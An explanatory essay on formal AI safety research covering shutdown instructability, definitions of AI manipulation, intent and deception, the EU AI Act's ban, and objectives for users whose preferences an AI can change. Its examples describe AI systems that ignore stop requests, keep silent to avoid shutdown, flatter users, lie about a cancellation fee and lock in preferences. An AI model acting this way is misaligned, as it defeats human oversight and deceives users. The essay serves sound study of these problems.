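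One direction of the proof reuses the argument about the lights. Take an obedient policy that ensures vigilance, and change the person in any vigilance-preserving way. They are still vigilant, by definition. The AI is still obedient, because the new utility comes after S in the causal order and can't affect it, while do(H=0) overrides whatever new rule the person follows for making requests. So the person still gets at least the shutdown utility given anything they might know, and E[U] ≥ E[U₀] follows. (The paper's chain of equations for obedience ends in 0 where it should end in 1.)

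To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a flawed policy and construct a person whom the flaw hurts. If the policy doesn't ensure vigilance, the person might not request shutdown when they have some information that means they should. The new person is the same, except that they lose a large amount α if the AI keeps running when they have that information. If the policy is disobedient, there is some information for which forcing the person to request shutdown would not reliably produce it. The new person requests shutdown when they have that information, and loses α whenever the AI ignores a request. Neither change undermines vigilance, and a large enough α makes the AI worse for the new person than shutdown.

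Suppose an AI is worth 10 to someone in 99% of cases, but ignores a stop request in the other 1%, which is a loss of α to them. Shutting down would leave them at 0. The AI's expected value to them is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01α, which is negative, and so worse than shutdown, once α exceeds 990. However rare the disobedience is, some person has an α large enough that they would be better off if the AI shut down.

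Carey and Everitt use the theorem to justify requiring obedience and vigilance with probability 1, since under any weaker requirement there are worlds in which someone fares badly because they failed to control the AI. But this argument only works if people can have arbitrarily strong feelings. If the designer only wants to protect people for whom α is at most 100, an AI that ignores 9% of stop requests still does better than shutdown, because 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 100 = 0.1, though few people would call that AI controllable. Whether probability 1 is the right standard therefore depends on which goals the designer wants to protect, as the size of the tolerance did in Turner's test.

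The qualifier excludes people who change what they want without changing what they ask for. Suppose the chatbot's users swap tastes, so that those who enjoyed the conversation now hate it and the others now like it, but everyone keeps making the same requests. Respect-obey then keeps talking to exactly the people who hate it, for an expected utility of −1/2. Under the theorem, this outcome doesn't count against the chatbot, which is reasonable, since the only obedient chatbot that could avoid it in this example is one that always shuts down, regardless of what people ask.

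It also excludes people who stop paying attention, which is harder to accept. Someone who has used a reliable assistant for a year will probably check its work less than they did in the first week. If the modeller treats this as a change in the person, the theorem doesn't apply, because the change doesn't preserve vigilance. The modeller can instead build the person's growing trust into the original model, in which case an AI that lulls people into inattention fails to ensure vigilance.

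Caution doesn't appear in the theorem, so an indispensable AI such as the accounting assistant can still be non-obstructive in this sense. Carey and Everitt therefore describe Dennis's conjecture as only partly confirmed.

### When an aligned AI has to obey

Manipulate-invert can disobey requests and still be shutdown aligned because its manipulation has a fully predictable effect on them. Suppose instead that the manipulation flips the request only 90% of the time. A manipulated person who asks the chatbot to stop probably enjoys the conversation, but might be one of the 10% on whom the manipulation failed. If the chatbot continues, it will sometimes keep talking to someone who wants it to stop, so it is no longer shutdown aligned. Once it has manipulated people, it can stay aligned only by shutting down regardless of what they say. To continue any conversation and stay aligned, the chatbot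 must therefore avoid manipulation and stop when asked.

Theorem 10 generalises this. A shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if the AI

- doesn't shut down in every case,
- settles by its own decision whether it shuts down (D₂ = S),
- is cautious, and
- is uncertain about the person's values, so that if the person asks for shutdown or isn't vigilant, shutdown might be what they would prefer.

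The proof is by contraposition. Suppose the policy sometimes ignores a request or allows a lapse in vigilance. Because of the uncertainty, shutdown might then be better whatever the AI has observed. The AI carries on after at least one observation, so it has a nonzero chance of running when it should have stopped, which alignment rules out.

The conclusion is only weak instructability because alignment does not constrain how the AI would treat a request that never occurs, such as one from a toddler who grabs the phone.

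The formal uncertainty condition is also stronger than its description in words. If a request or a lapse is possible, the condition requires that shutdown might still be better after *every* observation the AI could make, including a request to carry on. The chatbot example breaks this condition even under respect-obey, since a person who asks to carry on definitely likes the conversation. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the 90% example, although the reasoning is the same. The theorem better supports the general idea that an AI unsure of what people want has a reason to let them say so than any claim about how often real systems will be in that position.

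### What an instructable AI may still do

Carey and Everitt compare their conditions with the 2015 criteria for corrigible agents. Obedience covers assisting with shutdown, keeping the shutdown mechanism working and making sure subagents stop. Their conditions only partly cover the ban on manipulation. The main worry in the shutdown setting is that a powerful AI would use threats, deception or silence to avoid being switched off, and Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't influence people in these ways.

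This seems too strong for silence. Vigilance depends on the information the person has, which an AI can affect. Suppose an investment assistant knows whether a plan will succeed. The plan gains the client 10 with probability 0.9 and loses them 40 with probability 0.1, while shutting down gives 0. If the assistant says nothing, the client's expected utility from carrying on is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so they can let it run and still be vigilant. If it told them what it knows, they would stop the bad plans and their expected utility would be 0.9 × 10 = 9. The silent assistant meets all three conditions, even though it leaves the client 4 worse off on average and, in one case in ten, avoids a shutdown they would have wanted.

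The conditions also allow an AI to manipulate a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good at the same time. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure benefits that person by 100 and the manipulation harms them by 30, letting the AI continue is worth 70 and shutting it down is worth 0, so a vigilant person has no need to request shutdown. The AI could even manipulate the person into being vigilant. To rule out such influence through U alone, the modeller would have to treat manipulation as a harm too large for any benefit to offset.

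None of the three conditions refers to what the AI is trying to do, because Carey and Everitt wanted conditions that an assessor can test from outside. The assessor can test obedience by forcing requests, and caution by forcing shutdowns and seeing how people fare. Vigilance is harder to test, because the assessor has to know when a person would have been better off stopping. No number of tests can establish a probability of exactly 1. After 1,000 independent forced requests without a refusal, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the AI disobeys less than about 0.3% of the time.

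Judging behaviour also means that a badly designed menu that hides the stop button counts the same as a deliberate attempt to hide it, if the same number of people fail to stop the AI when they should. An AI that lies to keep itself running passes if the lie never works, so an assessor who tests only with sceptical people will learn little about how the AI treats anyone else.

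## Deciding which influence counts as manipulation

Carey and Everitt's conditions allow an AI to manipulate people on matters other than shutdown unless the modeller counts manipulation as a serious harm. To do that, the modeller has to define which influence is manipulation. The definition can't include all influence, because any useful answer changes what its reader believes or does.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper focuses mainly on manipulation that a system learns without its designers wanting it to. It doesn't settle on a definition, because each feature is hard to measure and creates problems whether a definition includes it or leaves it out.

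Suppose a chatbot's makers have trained it to maximise conversation time, and one user gets three messages from it in an evening:

- **A true warning.** She is about to answer an email that asks for her bank password. The chatbot tells her it's a scam, and she deletes it.
- **A selective truth.** She asks whether to move to a rival chatbot. It tells her, correctly, that the rival broke down twice last month, but not that it broke down five times itself. She stays.
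- **Flattery.** She says goodnight. It replies that nobody else asks such interesting questions, and she talks for another half hour.

| | Warning | Selective truth | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | None within this chat, but she may come back to a chatbot that protects her | Yes, it keeps a user | Yes, it gains half an hour |
| Intent | To protect her, to win her trust, or neither | Can't tell from one message | Can't tell from one message |
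| Covertness | Low, since she can check the claim | High, since she can't see what is missing | Partial, since she sees the compliment but perhaps not its purpose |
| Harm | None | Depends on whether the rival would suit her better | Lost sleep, unless she was glad to stay |

Using harm to define manipulation requires a baseline, as Turner's test did. Carroll and colleagues reject comparing people with how they were before using the system, since people change anyway and a news service that works well should change what they believe. Requiring harm also excludes manipulation that does some good. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because changing a default takes effort, and people disagree about whether that is a harmless nudge or an insult to their autonomy.

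### Incentives and the path test

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. Everitt and colleagues define a stricter concept for causal influence diagrams. Their "instrumental control incentive" concerns what an agent can gain through a variable X.

Let U be the agent's total reward, and let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made decision d. Now imagine that X behaves as if the agent had chosen d, while everything else responds to what it really chose. Call the resulting reward U(X_d). Given what it observes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is a decision d for which

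E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

The graphical test is much simpler. A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility node.

To apply this to the chatbot diagram, where U was the person's payoff, add a node R for the chatbot's own reward, with r = s. The definition covers only one decision, so fix the other by assuming that the chatbot obeys (o = h). This leaves the decision to manipulate, M, and the path

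M → H → O → S → R

passes through the person's request, H. The test therefore flags H. It doesn't flag L, the person's latent values. The chatbot would earn more if everyone valued the conversation, but no arrow leads from M to L, so it can't bring that about.

Whether an incentive on H exists depends on the model's equations. There is none in the original model, where manipulating doesn't change the expected reward. In the one-sided version, the optimal policy is to manipulate, which gives a reward of 1. The incentive exists there because the expected reward would be only 1/2 if H took the value it would have had without manipulation.

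A design without a path therefore creates no incentive, whatever the equations are. But a path shows only that some equations would create an incentive, not how strong it would be.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. One path runs through the user's opinions, so the recommender might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make people's clicks easier to predict. But a path also runs through the clicks, which the recommender is meant to influence. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that orders a student's maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without it.

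### Why an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient

An incentive to influence people isn't sufficient for manipulation, because the influence may be harmless teaching and the system may never act on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why training might not produce a system that acts on it, such as too little data, too little capacity, or settling on a policy that is only locally optimal.

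An incentive to manipulate isn't necessary either. Carroll and colleagues note that even an untrained system with random settings could manipulate someone by extraordinary luck. A more realistic case is a language model trained to imitate human writing, which includes plenty of manipulation. The model can learn to flatter even though training rewards it for matching the text, regardless of how its output affects readers.

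Even an optimal agent can manipulate without this kind of incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose users are equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. The recommender knows each user's taste and can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. Users watch anything that is addictive or suits their taste, and the recommender gets a reward of 1 each time someone watches. It can get the maximum reward either by showing people what they like or by showing everyone addictive content.

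We can add a variable C for craving, which only addictive content causes. A path then runs from the decision through C to the reward. But a recommender that gives people what they like would earn a reward of 1 with or without craving, so one optimal policy gains nothing through C. The definition requires a gain or loss under *every* optimal policy, so there is no instrumental control incentive on C. Yet the reward gives the recommender no reason to avoid the addictive policy, under which comedy lovers and drama lovers end up watching the same thing and their choices no longer reflect their preferences.

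Incentives are still worth checking. Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and a designer can change them before training starts.

### What it means for an agent to intend something

Including intent in the definition of manipulation helps to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. A system that tries random actions while it is learning may happen to take one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that calls this manipulation is too broad. They say a system intends a behaviour if an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They acknowledge that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent.

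Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they wouldn't have acted had their action made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus and get an inheritance. The bomb would also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were, so he intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's.

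This simple rule fails if Louis wants both of them dead. If either death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the rule implies that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of outcomes that, once guaranteed, would make some alternative action at least as good.

Their rule for deciding which value of a variable an agent intends is less convincing. It selects the best outcome the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues give a counterexample in which the recommender's users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which produces the highest reward. The rule implies that the recommender intends users to "watch" only when they are asleep, although the recommender cannot influence whether they fall asleep.

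Ward and colleagues' own definition allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. A policy intentionally causes an outcome in a given circumstance if

1. the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes that the policy produces in certain circumstances, including this one;
2. guaranteeing those outcomes in those circumstances would make some alternative policy at least as good; and
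3. no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do.

To apply this to the recommender that shows everyone addictive content, take "always show comedy" as the alternative.

| | Comedy lovers watch? | Drama lovers watch? | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | yes | yes | 1 |
| Always comedy | yes | no | 1/2 |
| Always comedy, with drama lovers guaranteed to watch | yes | yes | 1 |

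If drama lovers were certain to watch, showing comedy would be just as good. So, compared with this alternative, the recommender intentionally causes drama lovers to watch. It doesn't intentionally cause comedy lovers to watch, since they would have watched anyway.

The recommender that gives people what they like passes the same test, because it is also trying to get drama lovers to watch. The definition separates the two recommenders only if the model includes craving, which only the addictive one causes. Guaranteeing that drama lovers have the craving would also make "always comedy" as good as the addictive policy, so the addictive recommender intentionally causes craving as a means of getting them to watch.

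Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account depends on the choice of variables in the same way. They discuss someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a man whose body will stop it before it hits five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and killing him, the person counts as intending only to hit him, but if one variable covers both, the person counts as intending his death. A modeller can therefore make an agent look innocent or guilty by choosing how finely to divide up events.

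### Testing intent from outside

Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which checks whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed. They prove that the test agrees with their first definition if the agent would act optimally under any such guarantee and changes policy only when the new policy is strictly better.

They tried the idea on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When they told it to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

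Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence meant to guarantee an outcome also changed something else.

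An assessor could try the same test on the flattering chatbot by telling it that the session will last another half hour whatever it writes. If the flattery stops, the chatbot was probably using it to prolong the chat. If the flattery continues, the assessor learns only that the aim of a longer chat doesn't fully explain it, since the chatbot might also flatter people to get good ratings.

Ward and colleagues prove that intending an outcome requires the same path as an instrumental control incentive, from the decision through the outcome to utility. But intention concerns the reasons for the policy the agent actually follows, whereas an incentive concerns every optimal policy, so the addictive recommender can intend to cause craving without having an instrumental control incentive to do so.

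### Deception

Carroll and colleagues write that, on most accounts, a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver believes is false. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which doesn't have to involve false beliefs.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) formally defines deception in causal games with several agents. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the claim is false, and the other agent believes the claim but the deceiver does not. The paper defines belief through behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would act differently after seeing that it was false.

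Suppose the hotel assistant that falsely tells a woman that cancelling costs as much as staying earns £10 if she keeps the booking and nothing if she cancels. If it told her the truth, she would cancel and it would earn nothing. If she were certain to keep the booking either way, telling the truth would also earn it £10, so the assistant intentionally causes her to keep it. She acts as she would if she had seen the fee in the contract, and she would have cancelled if she had seen that there was no fee.

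The remaining condition, that the assistant doesn't believe there is a fee, needs evidence from elsewhere. For example, the assistant might freely cancel similar bookings when any fee would come out of its own budget. An assistant working from an out-of-date price list would tell the woman the same thing, but it would also avoid cancelling its own bookings. It would be mistaken, though she would still pay for the empty room.

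The chatbot's selective statements about its rival can count as deception even though they are accurate, because they lead the user to believe that the rival breaks down more often, which the chatbot has reason to know is false. The flattery counts only if she comes to believe something false, such as that the chatbot will miss her.

### Must manipulation be hidden, or must it bypass reason?

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative when nobody has lied. One account, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls the most influential in the field, is that manipulation is hidden influence. Carroll and colleagues lean towards this view. They argue that people who know someone is influencing them have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent, and coerced if they don't.

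Suppose the user knows that the chatbot is flattering her to keep her talking, and stays anyway. Persuasion seems the wrong word, because she got no reason to stay. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, which doesn't fit either, because she could have ended the conversation.

On a rival account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This handles the flattery better, because a compliment isn't evidence that another half hour of talking is a good idea. But the account covers too much. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may put smokers off without telling them anything new, and many people wouldn't call that manipulation. The account also has trouble with the selective truth. The chatbot interfered with the evidence the user received, but her reason was working properly when she weighed that evidence and drew a sensible conclusion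 from it.

Hiddenness explains what is wrong with the selective truth, and bypassed reason explains what is wrong with flattery that the user sees through, but neither explains both cases. A definition that required both features would be narrow and would exclude both cases. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour, requires influence to be covert but also counts influence that only interferes with deliberation. That would include the selective truth but still exclude the obvious flattery.

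Recent experimental evidence suggests that hiding matters a good deal in practice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that named the chatbot's tactics as they appeared, explained how each might work, and pointed out the objective it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface.

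This doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. The interface both exposed hidden influence and gave people reasons to distrust the advice, and the study can't separate the two effects. People can also know about a tactic and still respond to it, as the remaining 22% illustrates. Outside such an experiment, it is also hard to measure what people know. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

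### The test in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, turns several of these features into a legal prohibition. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". To fall under the ban, the technique must

- have the objective *or* the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
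- cause them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken; and
- do so in a way that causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Because the objective and the effect are alternatives, a regulator who can show that an AI distorted people's behaviour doesn't have to show that anyone intended this. But intent still matters because the word "purposefully" describes the technique. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which appeared before the law was final, interprets the word using Carroll and colleagues' account of intent, which doesn't require an AI to reason as a human does. On that reading, a chatbot's technique could be purposeful even if nobody at the company had planned it.

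Financial regulators have already had to decide whether market manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues note that it does in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Dropping the requirement makes enforcement easier but risks punishing people for accidents.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires only subliminal ones to escape notice, so flattery that the user sees through isn't automatically exempt. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* likewise treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

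The scam warning is clearly lawful, since it improves the user's ability to decide. The selective truth and the flattery might meet every condition except significant harm, because she loses only a more reliable chatbot and half an hour of sleep. If a similar omission led her to move her savings into a failing fund, the harm condition would be much easier to meet. The wording doesn't settle whether half an hour lost by each of a million people adds up to significant harm to a group.

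### What each definition needs to know

| Definition | What an assessor needs to know | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | The causal diagram and the reward, plus the equations to confirm a flagged path | Flattery that every optimal policy would use to prolong a chat, but also good teaching | Manipulation learned by imitation, or where a harmless policy pays equally well |
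| Formal intent | What the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed | Craving caused in order to keep people watching | Harmful side effects, and any means that the model leaves out |
| Formal deception | What is true, and what each party believes | The lie about the fee, and the selective truth | Flattery and pressure that create no false belief |
| Hidden influence | What the person is aware of | The selective truth, and flattery whose purpose the person doesn't see | Flattery that the person sees through but still responds to |
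| Bypassed reason | How the person reached the decision | Flattery, whether or not the person sees through it, but also pictures on cigarette packets | Sound reasoning from selected facts |
| Article 5(1)(a) | The technique, what the person would otherwise have decided, and the likely harm | An omission that costs someone their savings, if the technique was purposeful | Manipulation whose harm isn't significant |

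## Deciding which preferences count when the AI can change them

The flattered chatbot user lost half an hour of sleep, which was a harm unless she was glad to stay. Suppose that after a month of flattery she is glad to stay, and would be annoyed if the chatbot let her go to bed. An assessor who asks her now will find no harm, but a month ago she might have disagreed. Turner avoided this problem in his test by assuming that people have fixed payoff functions. In Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction, the person can change, but the modeller makes the change, not the AI.

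*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the AI can change what a person wants. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. The problem gets worse if its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, because it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would be horrified.

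### A decision process in which the person changes

A dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function of an ordinary MDP with a family of them, one for each cognitive state θ the person could be in. The transition rule gives the probabilities of both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, so the AI's action can change both. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs, moods and preferences. In practice, the reward function for a cognitive state is whatever the best available learning technique would infer from someone in that state, biases included.

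A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes expected total reward when the reward function for θ applies at every step, even when the person is in some other state. The DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two Bobs score the AI's actions like this:

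| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob also scores what happens when he is the other version. Original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Altered Bob wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he stops being one.

Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the AI acts three times:

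| Who does the scoring | Nothing, three times | Conspiracies, three times |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob, throughout | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Altered Bob, throughout | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The first two rows show that the model is normatively ambiguous. The last row, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, influencing him yields 100H − 200 and leaving him alone yields 10H, so leaving him alone scores higher at two steps, by 20 to 0, but influencing him scores higher at any longer horizon.

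Many recommender systems already maximise something close to real-time reward. If a company trains a recommender by reinforcement learning to collect clicks over time, each click depends on what the user is like at that moment, including any way earlier recommendations have changed them.

A defender of real-time reward might reply that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and if he isn't, original Bob should have given the AI's influence a more negative rating. To protect himself, he would have to rate the first act of influence below −170 over three steps, or below −800 over ten. But altered Bob could then raise his own ratings, and original Bob would have to go lower still. This escalation has no end, and the model provides no way to tell which Bob is reporting honestly.

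Real-time reward can favor influencing a person even when both their original and altered selves want the AI to do nothing. In another of the paper's examples, the person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their original state, but inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in their altered state. Doing nothing for three steps earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the altered self rates both actions higher. Adding these scores only makes sense if they are on the same scale, and a designer has no obvious way to check that.

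Putting θ into the state, so that one reward function covers every version of Bob, doesn't help, because the designer still has to specify whose scores apply at each step. The natural choice is to use Bob's scores at that moment, which is real-time reward again. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole trajectories, an ordinary MDP can express that choice, provided its state records the full history. An MDP can therefore represent an objective for people whose preferences change, but somebody has to choose that objective.

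### Preference lock-in and the reluctant poet

To avoid what happened to Bob, a designer might score everything by Bob's starting preferences. His later preferences would never count, so the AI should have nothing to gain from changing them. This works if Bob starts in his original state, and the AI then leaves him alone.

If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI shows him conspiracies for ever, which scores 300 over three steps, compared with −300 for doing nothing. If the AI did nothing, he would stop being a conspiracy theorist after one step. If some chance event returned him to his original state anyway, the AI would make him a conspiracy theorist again, although he would now rate this at −100. This is preference lock-in (the paper says "reward lock-in"). Asking Bob about his preferences again every so often may not fix it, because he would answer with the preferences the AI has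 maintained. The paper also gives a more ordinary example, a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, values at the start and then plans long conversations to suit those values. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later.

Lock-in can also happen through obstruction. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone in a cooking game, where doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. A player who only likes delivering finished soups might happen to put an onion in a pot and come to enjoy doing that too. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the onions to prevent this. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates instead, because the game offers three onion deliveries for every soup, so a player who has learned to love onions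 has more to enjoy.

Scoring everything by a person's starting preferences can also push them away from those preferences. The paper adapts its example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences gets him writing and keeps him writing, which scores −10 per step by his new preferences. With different numbers, the outcome could be arbitrarily bad for him by those preferences.

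An AI that optimizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, which is the intuitive answer, but it gets Bob's case wrong. Optimizing initial reward does the reverse, as long as Bob starts out as himself. Not everyone will share the intuition about Derek, since people sometimes think an ambition is worth an unhappy life. The paper labels pushing him into poetry as undesirable, but it warns that all such labels are its own value judgements.

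Parfit argued more broadly that people cannot in practice evaluate their lives from outside time, because they make every evaluation at some moment within their lives. An AI planning on someone's behalf seems to need an evaluation from outside time to settle which of that person's preferences count.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, R(t, θ) is the score a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t, θ_t is the person's actual state at that step, and H is the last step.

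| Objective | What the AI maximises, in expectation | Whose evaluation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t, θ_t) | The person as they are at each step |
| Final reward | Σ R(t, θ_H) | The person at the end, looking back |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t, θ₀) | The person at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × R(t, θ) | The person as they would have become without the AI |
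| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t, θ_t), with preferences evolving exactly as under inaction | The person at each step, whom the AI may not alter |
| Myopic reward | R(t, θ_t), one step at a time | The person now |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t, θ⋆) | One version, θ⋆, that the designer picks |
| ParetoUD | No sum: the policy must be unambiguously desirable and Pareto efficient | Every version the person could become |

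The next table gives the optimal policies for Bob, for Derek and for a recommender that can show either news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher when the user sees it, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. The results for Bob assume at least three steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait | Errs towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Conspiracies | Leaves him alone | News until the last step, then clickbait | Influence |
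| Final | Conspiracies | Encourages him until the last step, then stops | News | Influence |
| Initial | Leaves him alone, but locks in an altered Bob | Encourages him | Clickbait | Influence |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Inaction |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone, but keeps an altered Bob altered | Encourages him | Clickbait, until the user is disillusioned | Influence |
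| Privileged | Depends on the chosen Bob | Depends on the chosen Derek | Depends on the chosen user | Influence, if the choice is wrong |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Inaction |

Final reward has the advantage that people often judge better in hindsight, but it also gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate, because nobody's earlier objections count. Even with a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy earns 100 by the preferences he has afterward, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which people compare a language model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can win by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Derek's assistant stops at the last step, presumably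 because Derek then regains his old ambition in time to approve of all the poetry.

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting people mature at their own pace. It doesn't help Derek, because without the AI he would have kept dreaming of poetry, and the AI maximises the scores that version of him would give. It also forgoes helping people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

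The constrained version forbids any policy that alters how the person's preferences would have evolved. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. A therapy chatbot under this constraint would have to leave its users' outlook exactly as it would have been without therapy.

Myopic reward makes the AI ignore the future, including what it could gain later by changing people. The AI doesn't influence Bob, because the first conspiracy scores −100 and the AI doesn't look ahead to the later reward. But a short planning horizon removes only some of the reasons to influence people, as the clickbait example shows. Standard RLHF is also myopic if each whole answer counts as one step, so which of two of the eight objectives it resembles depends on what the modeller counts as a step.

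With privileged reward, the designer decides which version of the person's preferences to treat as correct. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The objective is sound if the designer chooses well, but it provides no method for choosing.

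### Influence that every version would accept

The last objective tries to allow good influence without anyone having to define it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every state θ that the person could reach,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by θ. So every version of the person must rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as its doing nothing.

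This is close to Turner's non-obstruction if the protected goals are the preferences the person could come to have. One difference is that in Turner's test the person acts on each goal in turn, whereas here all the possible versions of the person score the same course of events.

Inaction always passes, so the objective needs a second condition to make the AI do anything. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that pass, which gives ParetoUD its name. This means no other passing policy is at least as good for every version and better for at least one.

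In the paper's example of the objective at work, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can talk Taylor into either career. With invented scores, it might look like this:

| | Undecided Taylor | Taylor the cook | Taylor the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI encourages cooking | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| AI encourages teaching | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about the best career. But all three versions of the person agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career but must not leave the person stuck. The test only compares scores given by the same version, so multiplying all the cook's scores by 1,000 would not change the result. With that change, however, an AI that maximizes real-time reward would steer everyone into catering.

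If each professional would rate the other career at −1 instead of 3, neither policy passes. A coin toss between the two careers still passes, because it's worth 5 to the undecided Taylor and (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 to each of the two professionals. The protection therefore holds only on average, since whichever way the coin lands, the AI pushes Taylor into a career that one possible Taylor would have rated below doing nothing.

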